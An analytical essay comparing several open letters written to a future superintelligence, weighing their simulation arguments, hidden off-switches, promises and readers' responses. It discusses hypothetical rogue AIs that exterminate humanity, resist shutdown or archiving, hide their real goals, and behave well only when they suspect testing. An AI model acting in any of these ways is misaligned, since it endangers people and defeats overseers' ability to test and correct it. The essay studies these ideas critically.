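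Beyman proposes instead that the AI police its colonies by sending ships to each one every ten or a hundred years, with its latest instructions and the means to put down a rebellion. But the ships pose the same problem, because whatever commands them is also an agent far from the AI.

### Morality and sentience

The "Appeal" next asks the AI to consider that science or mathematics may one day reveal a universal morality, which the AI may not have discovered yet. If this morality values biological life and the prevention of unnecessary suffering, exterminating humanity would be wrong, so the AI may later be glad it kept people alive.

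This works only if a universal morality exists and the AI cares about it. According to the orthogonality thesis, an agent can combine any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. *General purpose intelligence*, an essay defending the thesis, says that in its most abstract form, it means that for any given goal, there is a possible algorithm of extremely high intelligence that pursues it. A highly intelligent paperclip maximizer could discover that killing people is wrong and treat this as a fact with no bearing on its goal, like the boiling point of mercury. Beyman asks what would happen to an AI that defied universal morality, but nothing would happen unless another agent enforced that morality.

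Three of the four authors had already questioned a strong form of the thesis in their 2020 paper. Häggström (2020) explained on his blog that they wanted to re-examine the usual theory of AI goals for an AI that has to deal with other agents. Miller and colleagues suggested that AIs in fierce competition might all adopt nearly the same utility function, the one best suited to influencing other agents. They added that their analysis did not weaken the case for worrying about AI. That makes sense, because goals that help an AI influence powerful rivals need not include concern for humans.

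The sections on sentience and human values also depend on more than self-interest. If the AI is not sentient, meaning it has no experiences, the appeal asks it to give its own preferences much less weight than ours, or at least to wait until humans have created a sentient superintelligence. This is unlikely to persuade a paperclip maximizer, which would pursue paperclips whether or not it could feel anything.

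The letter asks an AI that believes it shares human values but still wants to exterminate humanity to consider whether it has "dropped a negative sign somewhere". A reversed sign in its utility function would make it pursue the opposite of what its designers wanted. The letter also asks such an AI to talk to people at length before acting, and presents itself as evidence that its authors would value the chance to argue for their lives even if they lost. An AI like this would be much easier to persuade, because it means well and would want to find a programming error, and talking to people would be a good way to start looking.

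### The closing requests

"Appeal to AI Superintelligence" seeks to negotiate. It says that most people would happily go on generating training data if they could live at least as well as they did in 2023. If the AI can't see any use for humans, the appeal asks for a few more centuries to build machines that will look for one.

Finally, they ask the AI to "steelman" their case, or put it in its strongest form, and supply a prompt asking for the reasons to help humanity that the AI itself would find most persuasive. Turchin had likewise told the AI to imagine all possible reasons for preserving humans. The request is a sensible way around their main difficulty, which is not knowing what the AI wants. Beyman compares them to a lawyer who asks the opposing lawyer to argue his case. But an opposing lawyer wants to win, whereas an AI about to make a serious mistake would want to know. The risk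 is that a thorough search might also turn up better reasons for killing people.

In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer*, Miller and Turchin ask the AI to reveal its objectives, teach them about the universe and improve their minds just long enough for them to write the best argument for sparing humanity.

### What the authors took from Turchin

The *Appeal* acknowledges James Miller's own book, Nelson and Hall as predecessors, but it cites Turchin far more often. It refers to his message in eight of its 15 sections: those on option value, simulation, true goals, aliens, the hidden AI with human values, other branches of the multiverse, negotiation and cost. It doesn't cite him on the trap, the created agents or the steelman request, although all three resemble passages in his text. The section on true goals credits him only for the point about wireheading. Turchin's argument about mistaken goals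 relied on the AI's creators knowing the correct version, and the *Appeal* doesn't claim that they do.

Their additions include markets, the feigned retreat, deliberate self-deception, universal morality and the dropped negative sign. They leave out Turchin's estimates of the probability that the AI is in a simulation, the mass of a space habitat and the share of resources the AI should devote to us, and say only that keeping humans would probably take a "tiny" amount of resources. Omitting these numbers makes the letter much easier to read, but gives the AI and any human critic less to check.

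The *Appeal* also drops all the philosophical landmines except wireheading. It leaves out God, reports of alien abductions and the idea that the universe needs human consciousness to exist. Consciousness matters here only because it may affect whose preferences count. The *Appeal* offers no secret that the AI must scan the authors' brains to learn. The authors promise only to be kind to a superintelligence that respects humanity, if it turns out to be in a simulation they can influence.

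In a comment under Beyman's reply, Turchin said that an early version of his message had declared everyone else's attempts to communicate with AI invalid. To stay consistent, he had endorsed the *Appeal*. He thought it was better suited to the general public and to Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that had unsettled users a month earlier. He said he did not endorse Beyman's letter.

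### Chakrabarti's revision

Kanad Chakrabarti is a doctoral researcher in art at Goldsmiths, University of London. His project, *Reasons for Persons*, is about what would make a good successor to humanity. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as ukc10014, he says he wants to explore a form of AI alignment that does not assume humans must keep control indefinitely. In July 2024 he posted a link there to a first version of his letter, *Epistle to the Successors*. The revised version, *Epistle to the Successor*, followed on 29 April 2025.

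Chakrabarti (2025) copies some sections of the *Appeal* word for word, including most of its discussion of other branches of the multiverse. He omits nearly everything about mistaken goals, including wireheading and SolidGoldMagikarp, but reworks the trap. In his version, an AI whose designers imitated human cognition may, like people, have parts that it can't examine by introspection, and someone could have hidden a trap there. The AI could not then rule out a trap by searching its own thoughts, though it might still find one by studying its code as it would another machine's.

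#### From killing to replacing

Chakrabarti thought "killing" too narrow a word for what people should fear, so he asks the AI not to "Replace" humans. By this he means that it should not do any of the following:

- kill or enslave them;
- make them suffer materially more than they ordinarily do now;
- materially alter the ecological conditions that allow them to survive.

He would let the AI control the rest of the accessible universe if the risk of these harms were minimal. He calls the definition "inadequate, internally inconsistent, and vague" and relies on the AI to understand what he means. He mentions Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a happy city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, to illustrate the moral problems his wording leaves open.

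An AI could honour a plea not to exterminate humanity by keeping a few people in cages. The *Appeal* does ask elsewhere for conditions no worse than today's, but Chakrabarti's new definition rules out the cages explicitly. In exchange, he is willing to give up human control of the future.

He also asks for more than human survival. Where the *Appeal* refers to the option value of humanity, he usually refers to that of the whole biosphere. He argues that preserving it would take few resources, since life on Earth turns only a small part of the sunlight that reaches it into useful work. But how much an AI would sacrifice depends on whether it has to give up only the sunlight or the planet too. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, which an AI collecting the rest could easily spare. Sparing the planet itself would mean giving up far more, by Turchin's figures.

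The AI might reply that humans have rarely been so considerate to weaker species. Beyman argues that people who eat meat have no right to expect better treatment from a machine. Chakrabarti answers that humanity is "a work in progress". He points out that many people oppose factory farming and that societies have spent hundreds of years trying to end slavery. He himself calls this response inadequate.

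#### Humans as makers of meaning

The *Appeal* mostly tells the AI what might go wrong if it kills people. Chakrabarti also tries to say what the universe would lose. As far as he knows, humans are the only beings that create meaning as well as process information, except perhaps for the AI and its immediate predecessors. People make stories, music and buildings, sometimes at the expense of their health or wealth. Later generations reinterpret these works, and others comment on the interpretations. He admits that nobody agrees on why people do this or what it is worth.

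His instrumental argument is that human thinking may differ from the AI's and complement it, so the AI should keep a variety of minds. He suggests that a few people among the billions produce ideas unlike anything before them, while most of the others sustain the civilization that makes this possible. This is one of the few arguments in any of the letters for keeping a large population. Beyman thinks a few thousand people in a space habitat would provide almost everything an AI could want from humanity. But if one person in a hundred million has such ideas, a population of eight billion contains about 80 such people, and a habitat of five thousand probably contains none.

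A superintelligence might be able to create original minds whenever it needed them, without maintaining billions of ordinary ones. Chakrabarti also suggests that humanity would be a useful example of an intelligent biological species if the AI met others, and that the AI could show off the Earth to aliens as an "exquisite ornament". He calls the AI one of our "mind children", a phrase from the roboticist Hans Moravec, because it has learned from human culture. He concedes in a note that this might not create any moral obligation.

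#### A plea for delay

Chakrabarti asks the AI for a deferral, perhaps of hundreds of years, rather than permanent preservation of humanity's position. He also asks it to consult a reasonably large number of thoughtful people before it does anything drastic. He accepts that a successor may eventually take over, as long as it does not fill the universe with "mere 'paperclips'".

Chakrabarti even warns the AI that his letter may be biased, because humans' strong urge to exist may lead them to ignore the possibility that life contains more suffering than happiness. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has imagined a benevolent superintelligence that reaches this conclusion and decides it would be better for us not to exist. Chakrabarti invites the AI to present arguments for and against that view. The invitation exposes a weakness in the appeal to universal morality, since an AI that prioritized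 preventing suffering might decide against sparing us. The *Appeal* states that a morality which valued life and opposed unnecessary suffering would make exterminating humanity unacceptable. Chakrabarti copies the passage but omits that conclusion.

He is just as cautious about the argument from created agents. He rewrites it as the start of a "norm" against killing one's creators, which agents would follow unless they had overwhelmingly strong reasons not to. In a note he concedes that human ideas about norms come from beings with short lives who live close together and think alike, and that these ideas probably won't apply to an AI without significant changes.

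Chakrabarti's change to the closing prompt makes the letter weaker. The prompt in the *Appeal* asks for reasons that would persuade the AI, and Chakrabarti changes this to reasons that would persuade "a representative human". A representative human probably already wants humanity to survive, and an AI could write a moving case for that reader without finding any of it relevant to its own goals.

Chakrabarti admits that the effort is probably "quixotic", but thinks it may be "marginally more dignified" than doing nothing. He is alluding to "death with dignity", a phrase that Yudkowsky's circle used for improving humanity's chances even when they look very poor. He doubts that anyone can predict what a future AI will value or how it will understand a human argument. Like Turchin, he hopes that earlier, less alien systems will take in some of these ideas and pass them on to later AIs.

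## How much weight the letters put on the simulation argument

The simulation argument takes up about a fifth of each of the two main letters, more than any other single argument. Chakrabarti gives it much less space in his revision. In *Dear Paperclip Maximizer*, James Miller and Turchin make it the premise of the whole appeal.

| Letter | Space given to simulation | Stated chance of being in a simulation |
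|---|---|---|
| Turchin, version 0.79 (2021) | 8 of 41 pages (20%) | At least 50%, perhaps over 99% |
| *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (2023) | About 500 of 2,800 words (18%) | "Probably", with no figure |
| Chakrabarti, *Epistle to the Successor* (2025) | About 320 of 4,500 words (7%) | "Might", with no figure |
| *Dear Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) | The whole letter | Less than certain, with no figure |

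(The word counts leave out notes and bibliographies.)

Turchin relies on the simulation argument more than its page count suggests. He compares God to a simulator who can switch the world off, and makes the owners of the simulation a party to his proposed deal. He tells AIs at war with each other to cooperate because someone may be testing whether they can. In his conclusion, he says the main threat to a paperclip maximizer's plans is a wrong picture of the world, above all the possibility that it is in a testing simulation.

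### Turchin's four steps

Turchin first argues that the AI is in a simulation, and that this simulation is probably inside another one. He then argues that whoever runs the simulation is testing how the AI behaves, especially towards humans. He concludes that the AI should act benevolently, because otherwise the testers may switch it off or give it the worst outcome its goals allow.

In the first step of his argument, Turchin applies Bostrom's reasoning to AIs. Simulated worlds take fewer resources to create than real ones, so there should be more of them, and later superintelligences will want to study the creation of the first AI many times to see how it can go wrong. He adds the idea of a "one actor simulation", in which only the hero has a full mind and everyone else is a background character. No observer can be a background character, so one in a special position, such as the first AI,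 should suspect that the simulation is about it. He needs this point because an AI in a simulation about something else, such as bird populations, would have no reason to think anyone cared how it behaved.

Turchin also lists coincidences that might be hints of a simulation. The Sun and Moon look the same size from Earth. The Chelyabinsk meteorite fell in February 2013, on the same day that an unrelated asteroid made its closest approach. The Russian spelling of Jesus begins with the Russian abbreviation for AI. He says such hints have to be weak, because an AI that was sure it was in a test would only pretend to be good. But a test world with such weak hints would look almost the same as an ordinary one, so the AI could hardly find evidence that it wasn't in a test.

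The second step is that the simulators may be in a simulation too. Turchin wants developers to announce that they will test every AI in two or three nested virtual worlds, choosing the number of worlds at random. An AI that seems to have been built in China might then be an American one in a simulated China. If it broke out of one world, it couldn't know whether it had reached the real one, and someone at the next level might punish it. Turchin thinks the announcement could work even if nobody built the nested worlds. He also sees a risk that an AI convinced by this argument would stop serving its makers and try to please imaginary owners instead.

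Turchin gives several reasons for the third step. Developers test their systems for safety, and an AI that builds a successor has reason to check how that successor treats its creators. The testers may also have given the AI a random goal on purpose, to see whether it makes safe decisions whatever its goal is. This possibility is especially relevant to a paperclip maximizer, because its goal is the kind a tester might pick. Or someone may be studying how civilizations come to build AI, and may end each run once it has clearly failed, which for Turchin includes filling the universe with paperclips.

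### A larger version of Nelson's promise

Rolf Nelson's promise, which Turchin expands, is another reason to expect such tests. Nelson's friendly AI would test a single copy of the rogue. Turchin wants a friendly AI that controls a galaxy to build billions of copies of every plausible rogue design, so that captive rogue AIs far outnumber free ones. A rogue AI that thought about its position would then conclude that it was probably captive. The friendly AI would switch off or severely punish any copy that did not become benevolent.

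The large numbers are a response to Nelson's worry in *Things that could go wrong* that a rogue AI might make many simulated copies of itself. Turchin thinks the friendly AI would win such a contest because human welfare is its main goal, so it would be willing to use an enormous amount of resources, while the rogue could avoid the contest by giving up a millionth of its own. The rogue also has to choose while it is young and weak, and its opponent will be the size of a galaxy.

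Turchin's argument requires only that a friendly AI be built somewhere in the universe, not necessarily on Earth, and he addresses a request to any that reads his text. He even suggests that rogue AIs imitating a friendly one would also carry out the promise by simulating other rogues. When a reader objected that a superintelligence would already know his arguments, Turchin replied that commitments like this one would still help it estimate how likely it is to be in a simulation.

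The value of that information depends on how likely somebody is to keep the promise. A distant alien AI will not have read Turchin's request, so it would have to think of the plan on its own and guess which rogue AIs humans might build. A friendly AI might also refuse on moral grounds, because the plan involves simulating billions of civilizations and letting some of the rogues attack them. Nelson's *The Open Promise* (2007) allows for this problem by exempting people from doing anything blatantly unethical, such as breaking a future rule against hurting simulated beings. Turchin's request has no such exemption, and a rogue AI could work out that a friendly AI might refuse the request.

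### The half per cent

Turchin gives three probabilities, which he describes as minimums:

- The AI is in a simulation: 0.5.
- If so, the simulation is testing the AI's behaviour: 0.1.
- If so, the main thing it tests is whether the AI is violent towards its creators: 0.1.

Multiplying them gives

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, or half of one per cent.

The nested levels have no separate number. They affect what the AI should do if it seems to have escaped, but not the chance that someone is testing it.

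Turchin concludes that the AI should use at least 0.5 per cent of its resources to prevent a shutdown. He thinks acting benevolently would take less than a millionth of them, so the AI would gain at least 5,000 times what it used (0.005 ÷ 0.000001).

The 0.5 per cent is really the most the AI should spend. Suppose that a shutdown would cost it everything and that benevolence would certainly prevent one. If it spends nothing, it can expect 99.5 per cent of the paperclips it would make if there were no risk. If it spends a share *s* of its resources, it can expect 1 − *s*. Spending is therefore worthwhile only if

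1 − *s* > 0.995, that is, if *s* < 0.005.

The limit is lower if benevolence might not satisfy the testers. Mistakenly setting it too high does little harm to Turchin's case, because he asks for far less than the limit. Even if benevolence satisfied the testers only one time in a hundred, the AI could justify using 50 times the resources he asks for. The margin is smaller in his proposed deal, where he wants at least a thousandth of the AI's resources and the 5,000-fold return falls to fivefold.

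A more serious problem is that the calculation treats success in a simulation as worth as much as success in the real world. A simulator is unlikely to provide a whole universe to fill with paperclips. If the AI valued success in the simulation at less than about 1/5,000 of success in reality, giving up even a millionth would not be worthwhile. Donald Hobson, who commented on an early version of the message, argued that an AI that cared only about the real world would ignore the simulation.

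Turchin doesn't explain where the two figures of 0.1 come from, and they fit badly with his version of Nelson's promise. If friendly AIs had captured most rogue AIs, the chance of being in such a test would be well over half. His much lower estimate suggests that he doesn't rely on the promise. Elsewhere he says that an AI that accepts Bostrom's logic might put the chance of being in a simulation above 0.99, but that would only raise the result to about 1 per cent. The estimate depends much more on what the simulators want to know.

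### One term among five

Turchin also writes the AI's decision as an equation with five terms. In words, the value of preserving humans equals

satisfying the owners of the simulation + other uses of humans + keeping acausal deals − permanently removing the risk from humans − human atoms and habitat.

He says the total has to stay above zero for as long as the AI exists. For an AI that has spread through space, the two negative terms are close to zero, so if it had even a small use for humans, the total would stay above zero without the simulation term.

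Turchin says the simulation arguments are "much stronger" for a Young AI, which people can still switch off. A simple AI is easier to simulate, more useful to test and less able to tell that its world is not real. The AIs with the strongest motive to kill are therefore also the most likely to be in a test, and he hopes this likelihood will offset the motive.

Turchin's own minimum figures may be too low to deter an AI. Suppose a Young AI thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that people will switch it off if it spares them, and that killing them would safely remove this danger. It loses everything whether people shut it down or it is shut down for failing a test, so a 0.5 per cent chance of failing a test would not stop it. Turchin would need his other arguments, such as the warnings that an attack would provoke more resistance and that the AI still depends on people to run its power stations.

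Those arguments don't depend on simulation, and neither do the ones about hidden off-switches, mistaken goals and the uses of humans. But without the simulation argument, Turchin would have a weaker answer to the objection that an AI might ignore all very unlikely claims, as people usually ignore Pascal's wager. His first reply is that being in a simulation is not unlikely at all. This is true on his figures, but the chance of being in the kind of simulation that matters is only 0.5 per cent, less than the 1 per cent he gives to God.

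Turchin could also replace the simulators with other observers. He says his argument needs only the possibility that another advanced AI is watching, such as an alien one or one that humans have built in secret. An AI that was sure its world was real would still have to consider these observers, though Turchin gives no figure for how likely they are.

### Video games and Roko's basilisk

In the *Appeal*, James Miller and his co-authors suggest several reasons why someone might simulate the AI's world. Humans may be testing the AI's intentions. If they succeed in building a safe AI, they may later run a "massive number" of simulations to find out how likely that success was. Someone may also be observing human civilization, in which case killing everyone could end the simulation, and the AI with it.

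The authors get their largest number of simulations from video games. They imagine a future in which humans have survived and still enjoy games like *Hearts of Iron*, which is set around the Second World War. Over countless years, players might create a vast number of simulations of the period when people first built superintelligence. The authors tell the AI that if it gives this future even a "tiny chance", it should conclude that it is probably in a simulation.

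The letters contain no figures, but the reasoning seems to go like this. Suppose the AI gives the game-playing future a one in a thousand chance, and that this future would contain a million simulated AIs like itself. Multiplying the two gives an average of a thousand simulated AIs for every real one, so the AI should put its chance of being real at about 1 in 1,001.

This method gives extra weight to a possible future because it contains more observers like the AI, and philosophers disagree about whether that is right. An AI that rejected the method would leave the chance of the game-playing future at one in a thousand, so its chance of being in one of the games could be no higher. This objection is weaker against Turchin's captive copies if the universe contains many civilizations. If one civilization in a thousand actually makes a million copies, the captives will outnumber the free AIs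 by about a thousand to one.

Bostrom's conclusion was also weaker than the one in the *Appeal*. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that at least one of these propositions is true:

- Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage.
- Posthuman civilizations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own history.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

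An AI that thinks a future full of simulations is very unlikely can accept one of the first two propositions instead of the third. If it is about to kill everyone, it has an especially good reason to accept the first.

Even if the AI is in a game, it may have no reason to spare anyone. The authors don't suggest that players will reward an AI for kindness, and some players might find a hostile AI more exciting. The games make it more likely that the AI is in a simulation, but not that it is in a test.

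The same is true of Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong in which a future AI punishes people who could have helped to create it but didn't. The *Appeal* uses a version that Roko Mijic, who came up with the idea, had posted on Twitter a month earlier. In this version, an AI with human values simulates our world to punish simulated people who knowingly helped to build a dangerous AI. The *Appeal* says that this should make the AI it addresses think it more likely that it is in a simulation. But such a simulation would be judging the people who built that AI, and the AI's own behaviour might make no difference to the verdict.

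The letters also argue that an AI able and willing to kill us would have proved Bostrom right about the dangers of AI, and should therefore take his views on simulation more seriously. This is weak evidence, since many people share his fears about AI without thinking they live in a simulation.

The promise to be kind to a simulated superintelligence that respects humanity gives the AI a better reason to spare people than Turchin does. It offers a reward, while he relies mostly on the fear of a shutdown. Its authors can't guarantee that the rest of civilization will be kind too, but they hope decision theory will show people that kindness is in their own interest. The promise would matter much more if it came from people who actually ran simulations.

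The authors don't rank their reasons, and none of the other 14 sections depends on the AI being in a simulation. Removing the simulation section would still weaken the letter, because simulation is the only hidden danger or discovery they call probable. They ask the AI to allow for a "small" chance of a trap or of meeting aliens, and to consider the "possibility" of a universal morality or a hidden AI with human values.

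### The Epistle's shorter version

Chakrabarti leaves out the video games and the basilisk, although Mijic's post is still in his bibliography. He also cuts the warning that killing everyone might end the simulation. He says only that Bostrom's argument "might lend some credence" to the idea that the AI's reality, and perhaps ours, is simulated.

Chakrabarti keeps the suggestion that someone may be testing the AI, but usefully changes when and why humans run the simulations. In the *Appeal*, they run most of them long afterwards, out of curiosity or for fun. In his version, they run them in the run-up to the AI's creation, because they want the transition to a world shared with AIs to go well. He cites a 2018 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about a civilization that tests a possible successor in simulations before handing over control. An AI can take this seriously without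 believing in endless future video games, because it only has to think that its makers would be careful.

Chakrabarti also extends the promise of kindness to AIs in the real world, but drops the condition that the AI must respect humanity. He promises to be kind to any AI he thinks deserves moral concern. This is more generous, but it gives an AI less reason to spare people, because the AI could expect the same kindness from him whatever it did. He does repeat the *Appeal*'s remark that humans will probably treat an AI better if it treats them well.

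### A simulation run by a paperclip maximizer

Miller and Turchin took the opposite approach. Turchin had already worked on who might be running a simulation and why. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) tried to work out which type of simulation humanity is most likely to be in, if any, and how this affects the risk that someone will end it. Yampolskiy, who later co-wrote the *Appeal*, also co-wrote this paper.

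Miller and Turchin (2025), in *Our Reality*, argue that the simulator is probably a paperclip maximizer. As it spreads through space, it may meet other superintelligences, and it wants to know what they will be like so that it can prepare to fight or trade with them. It therefore simulates many biological species up to the point where they build a superintelligence, and records what they build. The argument has four premises:

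- Humans are likely to create a paperclip maximizer.
- Humans are fairly typical of species with advanced technology, so paperclip maximizers are common.
- Paperclip maximizers will spend a lot on working out what rivals they may meet.
- We are most likely to be in whichever kind of simulation contains the most conscious observers like us.

Miller and Turchin say this would explain why we live just before the arrival of superintelligence, why we see no aliens and why there is so much suffering, since a paperclip maximizer would not care about it. They also argue against the idea that we live in a simulation run for entertainment, which Miller had relied on two years earlier. They say history has no satisfying plot and most people have dull parts in it, whereas video game players usually prefer playing kings to playing peasants. Miller and Turchin tell Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of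 OpenAI, that this last point does not apply to them.

The theory has the advantage of not requiring humanity to survive. An AI about to kill everyone has reason to doubt that future humans will run simulations, but no reason to doubt that a paperclip maximizer will. Miller and Turchin admit the theory may still be wrong, because a paperclip maximizer might be able to predict its rivals without simulating anyone, or might simulate them so efficiently that the simulations contained no conscious beings. It might also conclude that it will never meet a rival.

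If the theory is right, however, it undermines the simulation passages in the earlier letters. Miller and Turchin think simulating a superintelligence might be dangerous, so it would be safer and use fewer resources to simulate the humans and infer what their AI would do. They predict the simulation will end or restart once humans lose control to a superintelligence. A superintelligence that had taken over and was still running would then have evidence that its world was real. A weaker AI might still be in the simulation, but the simulator would want to know what the AI was like and would have no reason to reward it for being kind, so the AI might have a reason to delay taking control but no reason to be benevolent.

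Miller and Turchin address their next letter, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer* (posted in July 2025), to the simulator. They ask it to keep the simulation running and make humans more intelligent. They also ask for a discreet sign that they have guessed correctly, preferably a large boost to their own wealth, health or intelligence. If there is no simulation, the letter has no reader. Yet only one of its nine numbered points uses doubt about reality as a reason to be kind. There, they argue that the simulator may be in a simulation too, and that whoever runs that simulation may judge it by how it treats the conscious beings in its own.

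Most of the other points are about how humans could be useful, for example by finding weaknesses in the simulator's plans or letting it practise diplomacy. Miller and Turchin add that the simulator has already put resources into simulating the Earth, so carrying on would take very little extra. But the resources already used don't reduce the amount needed to simulate the next century. In *Our Reality*, they had described the simulator as so keen to save computing power that it probably faked most of human history. Making people more intelligent could also spoil the experiment, because the simulator wants to know what sort of AI ordinary humans would build.

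## How readers received the letters

The *Appeal* set off a long argument on LessWrong. By March 2025 it had 41 points and 73 comments, more of both than any of the four posts Miller published on the site over the next 20 months. The difference was mostly in the comments. His essay on Adam Smith and AI had 34 points but only ten comments.

Turchin's message attracted little interest on the Effective Altruism Forum. It had a score of 1 and eight comments, four of which Turchin wrote. Chakrabarti posted his first version on the same forum in 2024 and got a score of 4 and no comments.

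These samples are small and self-selected, made up of people who already read forums about AI risk and felt strongly enough to comment. LessWrong also gives extra weight to the votes of established members, so a score is not a count of voters. The comments contain useful objections and suggestions, but they can't show how common any opinion is among the public or among AI researchers.

### The prize and the press

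Turchin had also submitted his message to professional researchers. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas about how to give a future AI the right goals. Paul Christiano funded the prize and made the final decisions. Turchin entered his message early, hoping for feedback. He asked readers whether the idea was sane, what other arguments he could add, and where his logic or grammar was wrong.

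He did not win the AI alignment prize. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, reported more than 40 entries and named six winners, who shared $15,000. First prize went to Scott Garrabrant for classifying the ways things go wrong when a system pursues a stand-in for what people want. More than 30 other entries also failed to win. The organizers discussed only the winners in the announcement and emailed feedback to entrants, so the result alone reveals little about what they thought of the message.

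Among the winners, Tobias Baumann wrote on the subject closest to Turchin's, threats against an AI. He suggested giving the AI an extra goal that matters little, so that blackmailers will target that goal instead. His idea is for programmers who can still change the AI's goals, whereas Turchin was trying to influence an AI that nobody controls. For the next round, Turchin submitted a different text, a paper with David Denkenberger on why a self-improving AI would seek military power.

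The magazine proto.life ran a feature on the message. It quoted two outsiders, Stephen Holler and Paul Shepherd, the founder of We Build Bots, and neither had a high opinion of Turchin's plan. Holler said that a destructive AI would probably be following its code rather than acting wilfully. This is not an objection to Turchin, because his paperclip maximizer has no malice either. Shepherd thought a catastrophe within ten years was unrealistic but allowed that one might happen within a hundred. His view was similar to Turchin's, who had told the magazine that a catastrophe probably wouldn't happen in the next century, although it could come in as little as ten years.

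The letter writers also cite one another. The *Appeal* cites Turchin, Chakrabarti cites both Turchin and the *Appeal*, and *Dear Paperclip Maximizer* cites an earlier essay by the same two writers. Smith College lists the *Appeal* among its economics faculty's publications and gives LessWrong as the publisher. Its recommended citation names only Miller, although four people wrote the letter.

### Readers who offered more arguments

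The most common response to the *Appeal* was to add to it. At least ten comments proposed further reasons, promises or alternative letters, while about six argued that an AI would ignore it. Readers of Turchin's message more often objected than suggested additions. The objection he heard most often was that a superintelligence would already know everything in the message, and he complained of having to answer this many times.

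One reader of the *Appeal* suggested an argument from open individualism, the view that there is only one conscious subject, who is everybody at different times. If that is true, an AI that kills humans is killing itself. The reader thought an AI that hadn't solved the problem of consciousness should give the view some weight. Chakrabarti took up the suggestion in his revision but saw that it could work against humanity. If the AI and humanity are one subject, it may not matter which survives, and the AI might have a good case for asking humans to step aside.

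Another reader argued that any agent that wants to control the whole universe makes itself a potential enemy of everyone else, so it would be safer for the AI to change its preferences and become tolerant. This is an instrumental reason, but an odd one to give a paperclip maximizer, which would expect a more tolerant version of itself to make fewer paperclips. It would do better to keep its goal and hide it.

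One supporter of Turchin's message wanted to add an appeal to loneliness and boredom. The commenter cited Voldemort in Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, interpreting him as dreading the loss of Harry, his only intellectual equal, because obedient followers bore him. An AI that killed everyone might likewise regret it once nobody was left to surprise it. The commenter also claimed that any advanced mind goes insane without enough input from outside. That is a generalization from humans and other animals, and a machine that doesn't get bored has no need of company. But the argument might persuade an AI that had picked up human tastes from human writing.

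Another commenter looked for commitments that an AI couldn't work out for itself, such as Nelson's promise to simulate rogue AIs. Turchin said his text contained three: the hidden off-switches, his version of Nelson's promise, and his proposed deal with the AI. This suggestion was more useful than most, because even a very clever reader can learn something new about people's intentions from a promise.

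One reader drafted a petition asking AIs that outlive us to bring humanity back. Another complained that the *Appeal* made no positive case for keeping people around, a gap Chakrabarti tried to fill with his passages on meaning and culture. A third wrote, "I don't want to die, AI," and thought a heartfelt plea from every person who wants to live would be more convincing than any of the arguments.

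The most personal response came from a reader who had been hospitalized for anxiety about AI. They said they agreed with the letter completely and that its arguments had helped put their mind at ease. Their relief was real whether or not an AI ever reads the letter, but it isn't evidence that the arguments are sound, and its writers didn't claim that the letter would probably work.

### Servile or condescending

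Readers who disliked the tone of the *Appeal* disagreed about what was wrong with it. One compared the authors to a frightened dog that whimpers before its master and occasionally bares its teeth for show. Another detected "passive-aggressive condescension". Both complaints had some basis, since the *Appeal* apologizes for wasting the AI's processing power but also asks the AI whether it has dropped a minus sign and whether it really understands its own goals.

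A paperclip maximizer wouldn't care about a letter's tone, but human readers might. The letters were meant to attract talented people who would improve the arguments, and a letter that embarrasses those people will be bad at attracting them, even if every argument in it is sound.

Writing the same text for people and machines causes another difficulty. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked Turchin whether his summary revealed too much, since it explains what each kind of message is supposed to do to the AI. Another reader pointed out that the AI could work out people's motives without the summary. That is probably right about motives, but some of Turchin's messages rely on the AI taking a suggestion seriously, and it may be less inclined to do so after reading that he included the suggestion to make it uncertain.

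### Threats and blackmail

One commenter called the *Appeal* dangerous and quoted Bing's chatbot, which had described the letter as interesting and creative but warned that it could have the opposite effect if an AI took some of the reasons as threats or blackmail. The commenter asked for a rewrite without anything an AI could take that way.

A chatbot's answer to one question is poor evidence of how a far more capable AI would react, and the answer may have depended on how the commenter asked. But the objection is good even without Bing's answer. An agent that gives in to threats encourages people to make more threats, so it may do better with a policy of ignoring them, even if that occasionally turns out badly. Three of the four authors had themselves suggested in their 2020 paper that an AI might change its own goals to better resist blackmail, so they have particular reason to expect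 that threats won't work on their reader.

The authors could reply that they are giving warnings. Telling a driver that the bridge ahead is unsafe isn't a threat, and an AI that ignores all blackmail would still have a use for such a warning. They say they have not planted a trap, and they don't control any aliens. This defence is less convincing for Turchin, because he asks a future friendly AI to punish rogue ones and publishes the request to deter them.

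The changes the commenter wanted would also be hard to make, because five of the 15 sections of the *Appeal* are about someone who might retaliate: the person who set the trap, whoever runs the simulation, aliens, a hidden AI with human values, and humans in other branches of the multiverse. The changes would mean cutting these sections or keeping only the parts about cooperation.

A reader of Turchin's message worried about how threats might affect the AIs that believed them. If developers installed off-switches that fire at the first thought of betrayal, in the reader's view, many AIs would trigger them by accident. Others might develop something like superstition, avoiding whole areas of thought without being able to say why. Turchin replied that he was only announcing a commitment to build the switches, and that their designers would find a way to limit false alarms. The superstition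 problem is harder to address, because an AI that avoids thinking about disobedience may also be unable to notice when it is disobeying.

Several readers preferred promises. One suggested that people offer an AI the same consideration they ask of it, by granting it rights, respecting its preferences and not threatening it. Another proposed promising never to switch off any AI completely, only to slow it down or archive it temporarily, so that no AI would have to fight for its existence. This reader admitted that people had already broken the promise by turning off Sydney, and that future AIs would know it. The promise would suit an AI that wants to exist, but a paperclip maximizer can't make paperclips while archived, so it would object to being archived almost as much as to being deleted.

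A commenter on Turchin's message made the fullest case against threats. Children grow up stronger than their parents and could easily kill them, the commenter wrote, yet parents don't fit them with electric shock collars. They treat children kindly, limit their access to dangerous things for a time, and prepare them to become equals. The commenter added that controlling people usually ends badly for whoever does it. The weakness of the comparison is that children inherit much of what makes them respond to kindness, and nobody knows whether an AI would respond the same way. Still, if an AI did have such a tendency, a letter full of threats would be a poor way to encourage it.

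### Pleading with the wrong party

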